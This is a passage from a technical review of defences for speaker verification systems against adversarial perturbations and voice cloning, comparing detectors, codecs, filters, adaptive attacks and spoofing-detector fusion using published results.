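Wu and colleagues found that odd-order moments worked better than even-order ones. To see a possible reason, suppose an attacked recording scores 0.70, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 over successive passes, because the first pass removes most of the attack. A clean recording scores 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, because each pass removes a little of the speaker's voice. The variance is 0.035 for the attacked recording and 0.0125 for the clean one, so both stand out somewhat. The third-order moment is 0.0045 for the attacked recording and zero for the clean one, because a steady decline is symmetrical around its mean. Odd-order moments may therefore be unaffected by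 some of the damage that the filter does to clean speech.

The table gives the detector's EER for three attacks, next to the damage each attack did to the undefended verifier.

| Verifier and attack | Verifier's EER under attack | Detection EER, 2nd order | 3rd order | 5th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-vector, JSMA | 80.52% | 19.5% | 13.6% | 13.8% |
| r-vector, BIM | 66.23% | 25.7% | 21.0% | 21.2% |
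| r-vector, FGSM | 57.36% | 31.6% | 29.9% | 29.4% |
| x-vector, BIM | 73.38% | 21.2% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| x-vector, FGSM | 68.83% | 25.7% | 23.5% | 22.4% |
| x-vector, JSMA | 57.36% | 28.0% | 19.1% | 20.4% |

Wu and colleagues point out that the more damaging attacks on the r-vector system were easier to detect. The x-vector results fit this pattern less well. JSMA did the least damage to that system, but with odd orders it was easier to detect than FGSM.

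These error rates are too high for practical use. Wu and colleagues also ran the detector, using the fifth-order moment, together with the r-vector system on an equal mix of clean and BIM-attacked trials. The share of recordings that the system wrongly accepted fell from 39.08% to 10.01%, but the share of rightful users it turned away rose from 8.87% to 24.24%. They considered this worthwhile because a false acceptance usually costs a bank more than a false rejection, but a bank might still find it unacceptable to turn away almost a quarter of its customers.

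### Vocoders

A vocoder damages clean speech less than repeated passes through TERA do, so the threshold can be lower. Wu and colleagues used Parallel WaveGAN, trained on clean VoxCeleb1 speech, and compared it with the Griffin–Lim algorithm, which needs no training. A spectrogram shows how much energy speech has at each frequency but not how the sound waves line up in time, so Griffin–Lim estimates the alignment and refines the estimate repeatedly, in this study over 100 rounds.

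Griffin–Lim distorts clean speech more than the vocoder does, and the difference matters most when few false alarms are allowed. At a perturbation limit of 10, the vocoder caught 97.30% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate and 88.60% at 0.1%. Griffin–Lim applied to the full spectrogram caught 84.64% and 44.72%. A strict threshold must exceed the score shifts of nearly all clean recordings, so a few badly distorted ones can raise it a lot.

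A second vocoder, trained on speech in six languages instead of VoxCeleb1, caught slightly fewer strong attacks and considerably fewer weak ones. With 1% false alarms, it detected 97.96% of attacks at a limit of 20, compared with 98.92% for the first vocoder, and 70.15% at a limit of 5, compared with 81.60%. Wu and colleagues describe the method as more or less independent of the training data. This is true for strong attacks, but for weak ones an operator should prefer a vocoder trained on speech like that its system receives.

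Adding random noise alone did not make the detector flag more recordings. When set to flag 1% of clean recordings, it flagged 0.97% of recordings with random noise added.

### Masks that hide part of the spectrogram

Masking is a simpler way to re-process a recording. It erases the parts of the spectrogram that carry little information about the speaker. If that information is concentrated in certain parts while the perturbation is spread fairly evenly, masking should remove much of the perturbation and leave the speaker recognisable.

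*Masking Speech Feature to Detect Adversarial Examples for Speaker Verification* (2022) applied the idea to the verifier's own input features, so the right amount of masking depended on how many features the verifier used. In *LMD*, Chen and colleagues instead masked the spectrogram and converted the result back to audio, which works with any kind of feature. They tried two hand-made masks. One erases the highest frequencies. For the ECAPA-TDNN verifier, it removed the top 79 of 257 frequency bands, everything above roughly 5,500 hertz. The other erases points whose energy is close to that of the neighbouring frequency.

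Both masks were worse than the vocoder in every test on this verifier. Against five-step BIM, the detection EER was 24.7% with the high-frequency mask, 15.5% with the neighbour mask and 11.5% with the vocoder.

LMD, the learnable mask detector, replaces the hand-made rule with a network that produces a mask $M$ for each recording. Chen and colleagues trained it on clean speech with the loss

$$\|M\|_1 + \lambda_s \max(0,\, |s-s'|-m) + \lambda_b \|M\odot(1-M)\|_2^2.$$

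Each entry of $M$ says how much of one point in the spectrogram to keep, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The first term is the sum of the entries, so it favours erasing as much as possible. The second term penalises any erasure that shifts the clean score by more than the margin $m$, normally 0.05. If masking moves a clean score by 0.12, this term contributes 0.07 before weighting. The third term is smallest when every entry is 0 or 1, so it pushes the network to either fully keep or fully erase each point.

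This loss includes the score shift, so the mask network learns directly to avoid changing the scores of clean speech, whereas a vocoder learns only to produce realistic speech. But training the mask network requires gradients from the verifier, so an operator who buys a closed system can't train one for it.

Chen and colleagues tested LMD under harder conditions than the vocoder study. They pooled attacks of different strengths and added white noise to the clean recordings until it was as loud as the perturbations, so a detector that only noticed extra noise would have failed. LMD's detection EER was at most 5.9% for attacks on the ECAPA-TDNN and at most 10.1% for those on a small ResNet. It did better than the vocoder, both Griffin–Lim methods and both hand-made masks on faint perturbations, where the speech had at least 5,000 times the power of the perturbation (a signal-to-noise ratio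 of 37 decibels or more).

### Fifteen codecs

Neural codecs, which rebuild speech from a small set of stored patterns, left much of a strong attack in place when used as filters. But Chen and colleagues (2024) found that some of them detect attacks very well. They compared 15 versions of six publicly available codecs under a ten-step BIM attack on an x-vector-type verifier. The table shows the result for the best version of each codec at a 1% false alarm rate.

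| Codec | Kilobits per second | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Descript Audio Codec | 6 | 97.90% |
| FunCodec | 16 | 96.32% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 4 | 86.74% |
| AcademiCodec | 2 | 73.55% |
| AudioDec | 6.4 | 71.12% |
| EnCodec | 1.5 | 31.83% |

EnCodec had the lowest data rate and by far the worst result. The score shifts it caused for clean and attacked speech overlapped, while the Descript codec and FunCodec left clean scores nearly unchanged and typically shifted attacked scores by 0.3 to 0.4. EnCodec is probably not a bad codec for detection in general, because Chen and colleagues also list an earlier result in which it caught 95.90% of somewhat stronger attacks, presumably at a higher data rate.

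But a codec's training seems to affect detection at least as much as its data rate. AudioDec has a slightly higher rate than the Descript codec, but using it detected far fewer attacks. In one pair of FunCodec versions, halving the rate from 16 to 8 kilobits per second made no difference. Replacing an English FunCodec model with a Chinese and English one at the same rate raised detection from 90.87% to 94.89%.

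The Descript codec improved on the vocoder mainly against weak attacks. At the lowest perturbation limit, it caught 90.97% of attacks with 1% false alarms, while the vocoder caught 81.60%. At the highest limit tested, 15, both caught more than 97%.

### Rebuilding speech from its transcript

The Mask Diffusion Detector from *MDD* rebuilds a partly hidden spectrogram with the help of a transcript. An ordinary diffusion model learns to estimate pure noise, but this one learns to estimate a mixture $n$ of the masked spectrogram $x_m$ and weak Gaussian noise $e$. Training blends this mixture into the clean spectrogram $x_0$:

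$$n = x_m + 0.1\,e, \qquad x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;n.$$

To estimate $n$, the network has to restore the hidden patches as well as remove noise. The transcript helps guide it because a perturbation that changes the apparent speaker barely affects the words. Whisper, the speech recogniser that MDD also uses, got only 4.69% of words wrong in the attacked recordings in Bai and colleagues' 2026 experiments.

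The detection test used 1,000 clean recordings and 1,000 attacked with 50 steps of PGD.

| Share of spectrogram hidden | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| 10% | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| 25% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| 75% | 57.3% | 60.6% |
| All | 47.6% | 55.4% |

Masking 10% of the spectrogram gave the best result, but it caught only 18 or 19 more attacks out of 1,000 than masking nothing. The experimenters trained a separate model for each row, so some of this difference may be due to chance in training. With heavier masking, the model distorted clean speech more and moved clean scores further, which raised the threshold.

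With everything hidden, the verifier identified speakers no better than chance, but the detector still caught about half of the attacks. This is probably because $s'$ had become almost unrelated to the recording, so the shift mostly reflected the original score $s$. A 50-step attack pushes $s$ higher than most customers ever score. Rejecting suspiciously high scores might therefore have caught many of the same recordings without any re-processing. Catching half of the attacks in this test is not evidence that a method removes perturbations.

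### What retraining did to the codecs

The same paper compared MDD with three of the codecs from the 2024 study and reached a very different conclusion about them. At a 10% false alarm rate, the Descript codec caught 74.7% of attacks, SpeechTokenizer 65.7% and AcademiCodec 58.0%. AcademiCodec's result is only 2.6 points above the 55.4% that MDD reached with the whole spectrogram hidden.

The 2024 study used the codecs as published, which their developers had trained on large collections of audio. For the 2025 comparison, the experimenters retrained them under the same conditions as MDD, whose diffusion model was trained on 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks. The table compares the two versions, using figures from Bai and colleagues for the published ones. The clean EERs show how well an ECAPA-TDNN verifier recognised speakers after the codec had processed unattacked speech.

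| Codec | Caught at 5% false alarms, published (2024) | Caught at 5% false alarms, retrained (2025) | Clean EER, published | Clean EER, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descript Audio Codec | 99.02% | 65.8% | 1.70% | 33.0% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 92.75% | 59.9% | 2.50% | 40.6% |
| AcademiCodec | 84.85% | 45.4% | 5.35% | 51.4% |

The two detection tests used different attacks and verifiers, but the last two columns suggest that the main cause was the retrained codecs, which no longer reproduced voices accurately, so even clean scores moved a long way. If 95% of clean recordings shift by less than 0.05, the detector easily catches an attack that shifts the score by 0.30. But if the codec shifts many clean recordings by 0.40, the threshold has to be higher than 0.30, and the detector misses the attack.

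*MDD* concludes that codec-based detectors may not generalise well when their training data is limited or poorly matched to the test data. The results support this and show that MDD works with less training speech. But an operator has no reason to retrain a codec on 100 hours of audiobooks when a better version is free to download. MDD also depends on a pretrained speech recogniser, text encoder and vocoder, and only its diffusion model was trained on the small collection.

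A July 2026 test supports using codecs as published rather than retraining them. Bai and colleagues used the published SpeechTokenizer against the same kind of attack as in the MDD experiment and detected 95.95% of attacked recordings, with 1% false alarms. In 2025, the retrained version had detected 65.7%, with 10% false alarms.

### How much do the elaborate models add?

Bai and colleagues mainly studied filters, but they also measured how much each one shifted the score. They set every threshold using only clean trials, at a 1% false alarm rate, and tested it against 50-step Euclidean-norm PGD. They took the MDD result from its developers instead of rerunning the method.

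| Re-processing | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| PnP-Diff, one step | 96.60% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 95.95% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 95.60% |
| AudioPure | 94.75% |
| Plain noise, 0.01 | 94.55% |
| MDD, 10% hidden | 94.10% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 93.40% |

Plain random noise worked slightly better than MDD, which needs a speech recogniser, a diffusion model and a vocoder. It also came within 0.2 points of AudioPure, so AudioPure's denoiser added as little to detection as it had to filtering.

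PnP-Diff, which learns what noise to add, did best. It missed 3.40% of attacks, compared with 5.45% for plain noise. However, Bai and colleagues had trained it on the same kind of attack used in this test, 50-step Euclidean-norm PGD against the same verifier. Plain noise involves no training, so it had no such advantage. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether PnP-Diff would keep its lead against other attacks.

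An earlier comparison by Chen and colleagues gave similar results. At a perturbation limit of 15 and a 1% false alarm rate, a method they call only "Gaussian" caught 96.84% of attacks. The method was presumably added noise, since Gaussian smoothing had done far worse in the vocoder study. Parallel WaveGAN caught 97.51%, "Gaussian" combined with a generative model caught 98.63%, and the Descript codec caught 99.32%.

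Both comparisons used fairly strong attacks, which almost any reasonable method can catch. The differences between methods grow when the attack is weaker. The Descript codec's lead over the vocoder was less than two points at a limit of 15 but more than nine at a limit of 5. Bai and colleagues tested detection at only one strength, so an elaborate model could still be worthwhile against attacks that barely succeed. Against the 50-step attack, plain noise gives an operator most of the benefit.

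All of these results also come from audio files fed directly to the verifier. In Wang and colleagues' loudspeaker experiments, the score-shift detector had an EER of 19.8%.

### Comparing two verifiers

A system can also leave the recording unchanged and score it with a second verifier, as Peng and colleagues proposed in *Pairing Weak with Strong* (2021). As Chen and colleagues describe it, a classifier learns from clean speech how consistent the two verifiers' scores normally are. In another invented example, a customer's recording scores 0.72 on one verifier and 0.68 on the other, so the two agree. If an impostor's recording scores 0.85 and 0.20, somebody has probably computed a perturbation for the first verifier.

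Comparing two verifiers' scores works only if the perturbation affects the second verifier much less. Ordinary perturbations are often weaker against a second verifier, as those made with MI-FGSM were in Chen, Guo and colleagues' experiments. But an attacker can compute a single perturbation against several verifiers, and those that Wang and colleagues made this way usually fooled a verifier they had not used. If both verifiers give the impostor a high score, comparing the scores won't reveal the attack.

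Peng and colleagues' method therefore pairs an accurate but fragile verifier with a robust one. Chen and colleagues object that robust verifiers are rare. Adversarial training could produce one, but in the speech synthesis experiment it more than doubled the EER on clean speech. A less accurate second verifier's scores would also differ more from the first's on clean recordings, so the detector would have to allow larger differences and would miss more attacks.

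## Which defences hold when the attacker knows them?

Adding faint random noise seemed to be one of the best defences when the attacker didn't account for it. In 2026, Bai and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of this defence, and the verifier's EER rose from 3.80% to 41.60%. The best diffusion-style filters did better, with EERs of around 10%, although the attack on them may not have been as strong as possible. Knowing the defence also helped attackers against most signal-processing filters and against a detector designed to withstand attackers who know how it works.

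### Attacking the whole system

In most experiments on filters and detectors, the attacker computes the perturbation on the verifier alone, without the defence. That perturbation exploits how the verifier responds to unfiltered speech, so almost any step that alters the recording can disrupt it. A low error rate shows that the filter disrupts perturbations computed without it, but others may survive the filter.

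An adaptive attacker optimises against the filter and the verifier together to find perturbations that still fool the verifier after filtering. If the operator uses a score-shift detector instead of a filter, the attacker also has to keep the shift below the detection threshold.

Testing a defence with a poorly executed adaptive attack can be as misleading as not using an adaptive attack at all. For example, when Joshi and colleagues tested a vocoder, attacks that used a rough approximation of its gradient missed perturbations that attacks using the exact gradient found.

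### Why random filters need averaged gradients

A filter that draws new noise for every recording has no fixed output to optimise. A perturbation that works with one draw may fail with the next, and the attacker can't predict which draw the system will use. The evaluator therefore has to look for a perturbation that works on average. If $s$ is the verifier's score, $X_i$ the enrolled recording, $X_j$ the impostor's recording and $P_r$ the filter with random draw $r$, the attacker maximises

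$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[s\big(X_i,P_r(X_j+\delta)\big)\Big]\approx\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R}s\big(X_i,P_{r_k}(X_j+\delta)\big),$$

where $R$ is the number of draws. Researchers call this expectation over transformation.

Suppose the noise disturbs the gradient for each sample by about ten times the true value. With one draw of the noise, the gradient has the right sign about 54% of the time. Wrong moves cancel right ones, so a step of the attack keeps 8% of its full effect. If the attacker averages 100 draws, the sign is right 84% of the time and the step keeps 68% of its effect. With 400 draws, it keeps 95%.

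An evaluator who skips the averaging mostly measures how much the noise hinders gradient estimation. An attacker who has the filter can overcome this with more computing time.

### The 2026 test of noise and diffusion filters

Bai and colleagues repeated their 50-step MI-FGSM attack on the ECAPA-TDNN verifier, this time computing gradients through the filter and the verifier together. They then removed the filter and scored the same attacked recordings again. The table lists the EERs alongside those from the ordinary attack.

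| Filter | Attacker ignores the filter | Attacker accounts for the filter | Same adaptive recordings, filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise, 0.01 | 3.80% | 41.60% | 2.40% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 6.70% | 53.30% | 1.20% |
| AudioPure | 3.85% | 10.40% | 8.60% |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 4.45% | 11.15% | 14.60% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 4.10% | 9.35% | 2.70% |
| PnP-Diff, then AudioPure's denoiser | 4.35% | 11.95% | 14.60% |
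| PnP-Diff, then its own denoiser | 5.45% | 20.60% | 5.10% |

With PnP-Gaussian, the verifier did worse than random guessing. Plain noise helped a little, since the undefended verifier had an EER of 69.35%, but a system that gets four in ten decisions wrong is unusable. PnP-Diff with two steps did best, though the attack more than doubled the verifier's EER.

Bai and colleagues don't mention averaging gradients over the random noise. Their attack may have done some averaging anyway, because MI-FGSM adds up the gradients from all earlier steps. If the filter drew new noise at each step, the last step combined gradients from 50 draws, but each gradient came from a different version of the input. Without proper averaging, the error rates in the third column are best read as minimums, because a more careful attacker might do much more damage.

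The adaptive attack produced an EER of 10.40% with AudioPure and 41.60% with plain noise, and this gap is a particular reason for doubt. AudioPure adds noise and then runs a denoiser, but the denoiser had almost no effect under the ordinary attack. The filtered recordings are also nearly alike, scoring 1.442 with AudioPure and 1.437 with plain noise on PESQ, a measure of speech quality. If the verifier receives almost the same audio from both filters, a perturbation that survives one should usually survive the other.

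The denoiser may have made the gradients less reliable, so that the attack missed perturbations that would have worked. Not every network has this effect, since the attacker also had to compute gradients through PnP-Gaussian's noise predictor and succeeded easily. Or the denoiser may remove perturbations that survive noise. An evaluator could check by passing the recordings that defeated plain noise through AudioPure. If they still fool the verifier, the 10.40% reflects a weak attack. Bai and colleagues do not report this test, and the same doubt applies to PnP-Diff, which also adds random noise.

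Their adaptive results cover only one attack algorithm at one length. Longer attacks did more damage to the undefended verifier, so longer adaptive attacks might also do more damage to the filters. They report no adaptive results for the codecs or for DAP, the diffusion filter trained on attacked speech.

In 2021, Wu and colleagues ran a milder test on their self-supervised filter. The attacker computed the perturbation through one copy of the filter, while the system passed the speech through nine. The other eight copies could disrupt a perturbation that didn't account for them. All nine copies have the same weights, so an attacker who has one copy could compute the perturbation through all nine, given more memory and computing time. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the filter holds against a fully informed attacker.

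### Twenty-two ways of altering the input

In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen and colleagues tested 22 transformations as defences: four that work on the waveform over time, three frequency filters or resampling methods, seven settings of standard speech compression such as MP3 and Opus, and eight versions of a new method called feature compression. They used an i-vector system that identified ten enrolled speakers. The bounded attacks could change each waveform sample by at most 0.002.

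Some transformations failed even when the attacker ignored them. Under 100-step PGD, accuracy was 0% with mean smoothing, the low-pass filter or the band-pass filter. It was between 20% and 25% with median smoothing, Opus or the best feature compression method, 67.2% with quantisation (rounding the samples to coarser values) and 81.2% with added noise.

Chen and colleagues then adapted the attacks to each transformation. If a transformation had no usable gradient, they computed the gradient as if it left the recording unchanged, and if it was random, they averaged over draws. The table shows the effect on each group, for attackers who had the system's weights and for those who could only query it.

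| Transformation | Attacker has the weights | Attacker can only query |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, resampling and frequency filters | less protection | mostly less protection |
| Quantisation | less protection | less protection |
| Compression at a fixed bit rate | not broken within the fixed bounds | less protection |
| Compression at a variable bit rate | less protection | protection held or improved |
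| Added noise and feature compression | less protection | mostly still effective |

Compression at a fixed bit rate seems to hold against white-box attacks when other defences fail, but the attack may have used a bad gradient. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of compression changes a recording much more than quantisation or variable-rate compression does, partly because the output no longer lines up with the input in time. They expect an attack with a better approximation of the gradient to work. When they set no limit on the size of the perturbation, the adaptive Carlini–Wagner attack usually succeeded against these methods. Against AAC compression it needed about 100 times as much perturbation power as the ordinary attack on the unprotected system, but the signal-to-noise ratio was still 32.67 decibels, which is typical of white-box attacks on unprotected verifiers.

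Random transformations worked better against attackers who could only query the system. Fresh noise can hide the small score differences that the FAKEBOB attack relies on. Added noise is therefore more useful to an operator who keeps the model secret than to one who uses a public model. Chen and colleagues suggest that other query-based methods, which have broken random defences for images, might also work against speaker verification, but they didn't test them.

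They also criticise an earlier study that tested added noise, an autoencoder and a generative adversarial network without properly accounting for the noise's randomness. The description fits Joshi and colleagues' comparison. If the criticism is right, the comparison's accuracy figures for added noise, alone or with a vocoder or autoencoder, are too high.

### Adversarial training with feature compression

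Chen and colleagues had more success when they combined a transformation with adversarial training. Their feature compression method groups similar windows of the feature grid and replaces each group with its average. At a compression ratio of one half, 300 windows become 150. The grouping algorithm starts from randomly chosen windows, so the same recording gives slightly different results each time.

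The network was trained to identify 251 LibriSpeech speakers, with each transformation built in as an extra layer. The attacks accounted for the transformation and averaged over 50 draws when it was random. The table gives identification accuracy. Kenansville, the last attack, uses signal processing to distort speech and needs access only to the system's decisions.

| Training and transformation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB | Kenansville |
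|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.06% | 0% | 0.35% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial | 95.67% | 53.83% | 85.63% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial, quantisation | 95.74% | 64.08% | 79.84% | 0.31% |
| Adversarial, added noise | 95.57% | 59.22% | 94.69% | 39.80% |
| Adversarial, mean smoothing | 93.59% | 43.12% | 83.55% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial, median smoothing | 92.76% | 44.13% | 76.38% | 0.17% |
| Adversarial, resampling | 95.32% | 44.06% | 79.91% | 0.69% |
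| Adversarial, feature compression | 97.81% | 85.50% | 98.08% | 39.94% |

Adding smoothing or resampling to adversarial training made the network less accurate under PGD attacks, while adding feature compression improved every reported result. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to feature compression's random grouping, which gives the network more varied examples during training.

The accuracy of 85.50% did not hold under a stronger attack, tested on a random sample of 1,000 recordings. Accuracy kept falling as the attack averaged more draws, and levelled off only at about 275. With that many draws and a smaller step size, accuracy was 60.62%. Adversarial training alone fell to 47.0% after similar tuning, so the benefit of feature compression shrank from 31.7 percentage points to 13.6. For the network with added noise, accuracy levelled off at about 50 draws.

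This experiment shows how much an evaluator can overrate a randomised defence, even after averaging 50 draws. Some of the protection was still real, because accuracy levelled off well above the level achieved by adversarial training alone.

The randomness also made the attack slower. An attack of 100 steps with 275 draws per step needs 27,500 passes through the system instead of 100. If each pass took a tenth of a second, the attacker would need about 46 minutes per recording instead of ten seconds. The delay would not stop a patient attacker who has a copy of the model, but it might stop one who has to send each query to a bank.

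The results come from a network that identifies known speakers, so they can't be converted into a verifier's EER. The PGD test also bounded the size of the attacker's perturbation. Chen and colleagues fooled the combined defence almost every time with a strong, unbounded version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the signal-to-noise ratio fell to 15.61 decibels, which makes the perturbation much easier to hear.

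### FraudWhistler, a detector for informed attackers

An attacker can also include a detector in the objective. Chen and colleagues note that this might defeat both classifiers trained on attacks and systems that compare two verifiers, since nobody had yet tested either against an adaptive attacker.

In *FraudWhistler*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) chose the parts of their detector on the assumption that the attacker would know them. They measured how much more each kind of distortion lowered the score of an attacked recording than that of a clean one. They then repeated the measurement after the attacker had optimised the perturbation to survive that distortion. These are some of the results for an ECAPA-TDNN verifier.

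| Distortion | Extra fall in score, ordinary attack | Extra fall in score, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Standard audio codec | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Quantisation | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Reverberation | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Smoothing | 0.43 | −0.20 |
| Griffin–Lim | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Resampling | 0.34 | −0.09 |

A negative value means the attacked recording's score fell less than the clean one's. A detector that flags large falls in the score would then reject honest users before attackers. Griffin–Lim appears to resist the adaptive attack completely, but Wang and colleagues had to approximate its gradient, so the attack may have been weak. They left Griffin–Lim out because it was too slow.

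FraudWhistler distorts a recording with noise, reverberation, quantisation, a codec and two methods that delete short stretches of sound or narrow frequency bands. It applies noise and quantisation at two strengths each. One noise setting is almost as loud as the speech, which would ruin the recording if the verifier had to accept or reject it from that distorted copy alone. FraudWhistler then collects the score shifts, their variance, range, average and maximum, and the differences between settings of the same distortion. A one-class classifier, trained only on clean recordings, decides whether the pattern is normal.

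The detector flagged 87.8% of perturbed recordings in the verification test when attackers did not take it into account. The paper's headline accuracy of 98.7% is an average over five attack algorithms and also counts attacks that the speaker recognition system resisted without the detector. The share of clean recordings handled correctly fell from 99.67% to 94.33%, so more than one in twenty honest users would face a false alarm. The detector also worked when Wang and colleagues played the attacks through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them on phones, although loud background noise alone stopped most of those attacks.

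In the adaptive test, the attacker looked for a perturbation that gave the desired result on the original recording and on all six distorted versions, averaging gradients over the random distortions. The attack succeeded more often as Wang and colleagues allowed larger perturbations, reaching a success rate of about 75% when the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 15 decibels. At 15 decibels, the speech has about 30 times as much power as the perturbation.

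Wang and colleagues nevertheless give the system's worst-case accuracy against adaptive attacks as 84%. They asked 31 volunteers to identify attacked recordings by ear and compared their accuracy with the system's at each perturbation limit. As the limit rose, the listeners did better and the system did worse, and the two were equal at 84%. Wang and colleagues count stronger attacks as unsuccessful because people would notice them. This makes sense if someone is listening, but an automated telephone service may have no listener. For such a service, the attacker's 75% success rate is more relevant than the 84%.

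The listening test can also overstate how well people detect attacks. Wang and colleagues describe playing 60 attacked recordings to each person and mention no clean ones, so a volunteer who called every recording suspicious would have scored 100%.

Even the 75% may underestimate an informed attacker, because the attacker in this test tried to make the scores agree across the distortions but did not optimise the classifier's output directly. Wang and colleagues suggest making the distortions less predictable. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that this would slow the attack but not necessarily prevent it, because an attacker can average over more draws.

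### A guarantee against small perturbations

An adaptive test can show that a defence fails, but it can't prove that no better attack exists. Certified robustness can prove this for perturbations below a certain size. The usual method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a recording, adds separate Gaussian noise to each, and takes the majority decision. The noise filters above add noise only once and use the resulting score.

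Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the most common decision has a probability of at least $p_A$, and any other decision has a probability of at most $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the majority decision cannot change if the perturbation's Euclidean length is below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $R$ is a radius, not a number of draws. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a distance from the middle of the normal distribution, measured in standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28.

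The guarantee works because the noisy copies of a clean recording overlap heavily with those of a slightly perturbed one. If the perturbation is much smaller than the noise, the two sets of copies are too similar for the verifier to treat them very differently. For example, suppose the verifier rejects 90% of an impostor's noisy copies when $\sigma$ is 0.01. A perturbation with a length of 0.005 can reduce that share to no less than 78%, whatever the attacker knows. The impostor can win a majority only if the length reaches

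$$R=\frac{0.01}{2}(1.28+1.28)\approx0.013.$$

This radius is small compared with the attacks in recent experiments. If Bai and colleagues' Euclidean limit of 6,400 is on the 16-bit scale, it equals about 0.195 when full scale is 1, or 15 times the radius. For a change spread evenly over a three-second recording, the certificate would cover about two 16-bit units per sample, compared with the 30 units allowed in their maximum-norm attacks.

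A more consistent verifier would increase the radius, but not by enough. Even if it made the same decision on all of 100,000 noisy copies, an evaluator could certify a radius of only about 0.038 with 99.9% confidence. More noise would also help, but with $p_A$ still at 0.9, its standard deviation would have to be about 0.15 to cover a length of 0.195. In the 2023 tests of DAP, noise a third as strong raised the clean EER to nearly 10%. Training the verifier on noisy speech might reduce this damage, but it would have to work with far stronger noise than any used in the noise filters.

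## Do these methods protect against cloned and replayed voices?

Filters, score-shift detectors and adversarial training do little against a good clone, because they counter small computed changes to the audio and a clone need not contain any. An operator needs a separate spoofing detector for clones and replays. In a large 2024 challenge, the best detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 2.59%, but another that had made almost no errors on an earlier test had an EER of 29.12%. Attackers can also perturb audio to fool the spoofing detector.

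### Why a clone survives filtering

A clone scores high because it sounds like the customer, not because of a perturbation that a filter could remove. In the earlier example, the bank's verifier accepts scores of 0.45 or more, and its detector flags shifts above 0.08. Suppose an impostor submits a clone that scores 0.68 before filtering and 0.65 afterwards. The verifier accepts it both times, and the detector doesn't flag the shift of 0.03, which is no larger than the shift for the customer's own clean recording.

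A better filter wouldn't help against cloned voices, because it is meant to preserve the features that identify the speaker, and the cloning system has copied those features. Adversarial training also fails, because it keeps small changes in the input from moving an embedding, but a clone's embedding is already close to the victim's.

Accuracy against ordinary impostors does little to protect a verifier from cloned voices either. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) tested an ECAPA-TDNN verifier whose EER was about 5% against ordinary impostors and much higher against impostors who used synthetic or converted speech.

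Filters can interfere with spoofing detection. A filter that uses a vocoder or neural codec rebuilds a live recording with the same kind of network that produces synthetic speech, so the result may contain similar artifacts. The spoofing detector should receive the original audio instead.

### From a recording to a spoofing score

Cloning systems leave traces in the sound that live speech doesn't have, and a spoofing detector learns to recognise them.

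Most of the best recent detectors start with a pretrained self-supervised model such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM. *Spoofing Attacker Also Benefits from Self-Supervised Pretrained Model* (2023) describes a typical design:

1. The self-supervised model takes in 64,600 samples, about four seconds of audio, and outputs 201 vectors of 768 numbers each, or one vector for every 20 milliseconds.
2. A further layer shortens the vectors.
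3. Six residual blocks, the building blocks of a ResNet, look for patterns across the vectors.
4. The last layer gives one score for live speech and one for spoofed speech.

Developers train the classifier on live and spoofed speech with the cross-entropy loss and often adjust the self-supervised model at the same time.

### Combining the detector with the verifier

A spoofing detector can't replace the verifier, because it isn't designed to reject an impostor speaking live in their own voice. The simplest way to combine them is in series, with the detector rejecting anything that looks spoofed and the verifier checking the identity of the rest. Suppose the detector misses 3% of clones and the verifier accepts 70% of those. About 2% of clones then get in. If the detector also rejects 3% of live speech and the verifier rejects 1% of genuine users, the combined system rejects about 4% of genuine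 users.

The alternative is fusion, which merges the two scores into one and applies a single threshold. A plain average is risky because a high score on one check can make up for a low score on the other. In this invented example, both scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5.

| Caller | Verifier's score | Detector's score | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
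| Impostor with a clone | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Impostor's own voice | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Averaging the detector's and verifier's scores lets in the impostor who speaks in their own voice, while taking the lower score rejects both that impostor and the one who uses a cloned or replayed voice. One team in the ASVspoof 5 challenge used the lower score. Another raised the detector's score to the thousandth power and multiplied it by the verifier's. A detector score of 0.9999 then becomes 0.90, but 0.99 becomes 0.00004, so the detector acts almost like a pass/fail check before the verifier. Developers can also optimise the two parts together, as in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025).

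### One measure for three kinds of error

The combined system can reject a rightful user, accept an impostor's own voice or accept a spoofed recording. ASVspoof 5 sums up all three with the architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF), which works for any design that outputs one final score. It starts from assumed proportions of callers: 94.05% rightful users, 0.95% ordinary impostors and 5% spoofing attacks. Each false acceptance counts ten times as much as a false rejection. After scaling, the cost is

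$$\text{a-DCF} = 1.58\,P_{\text{reject}} + 0.16\,P_{\text{impostor}} + 0.84\,P_{\text{spoof}},$$

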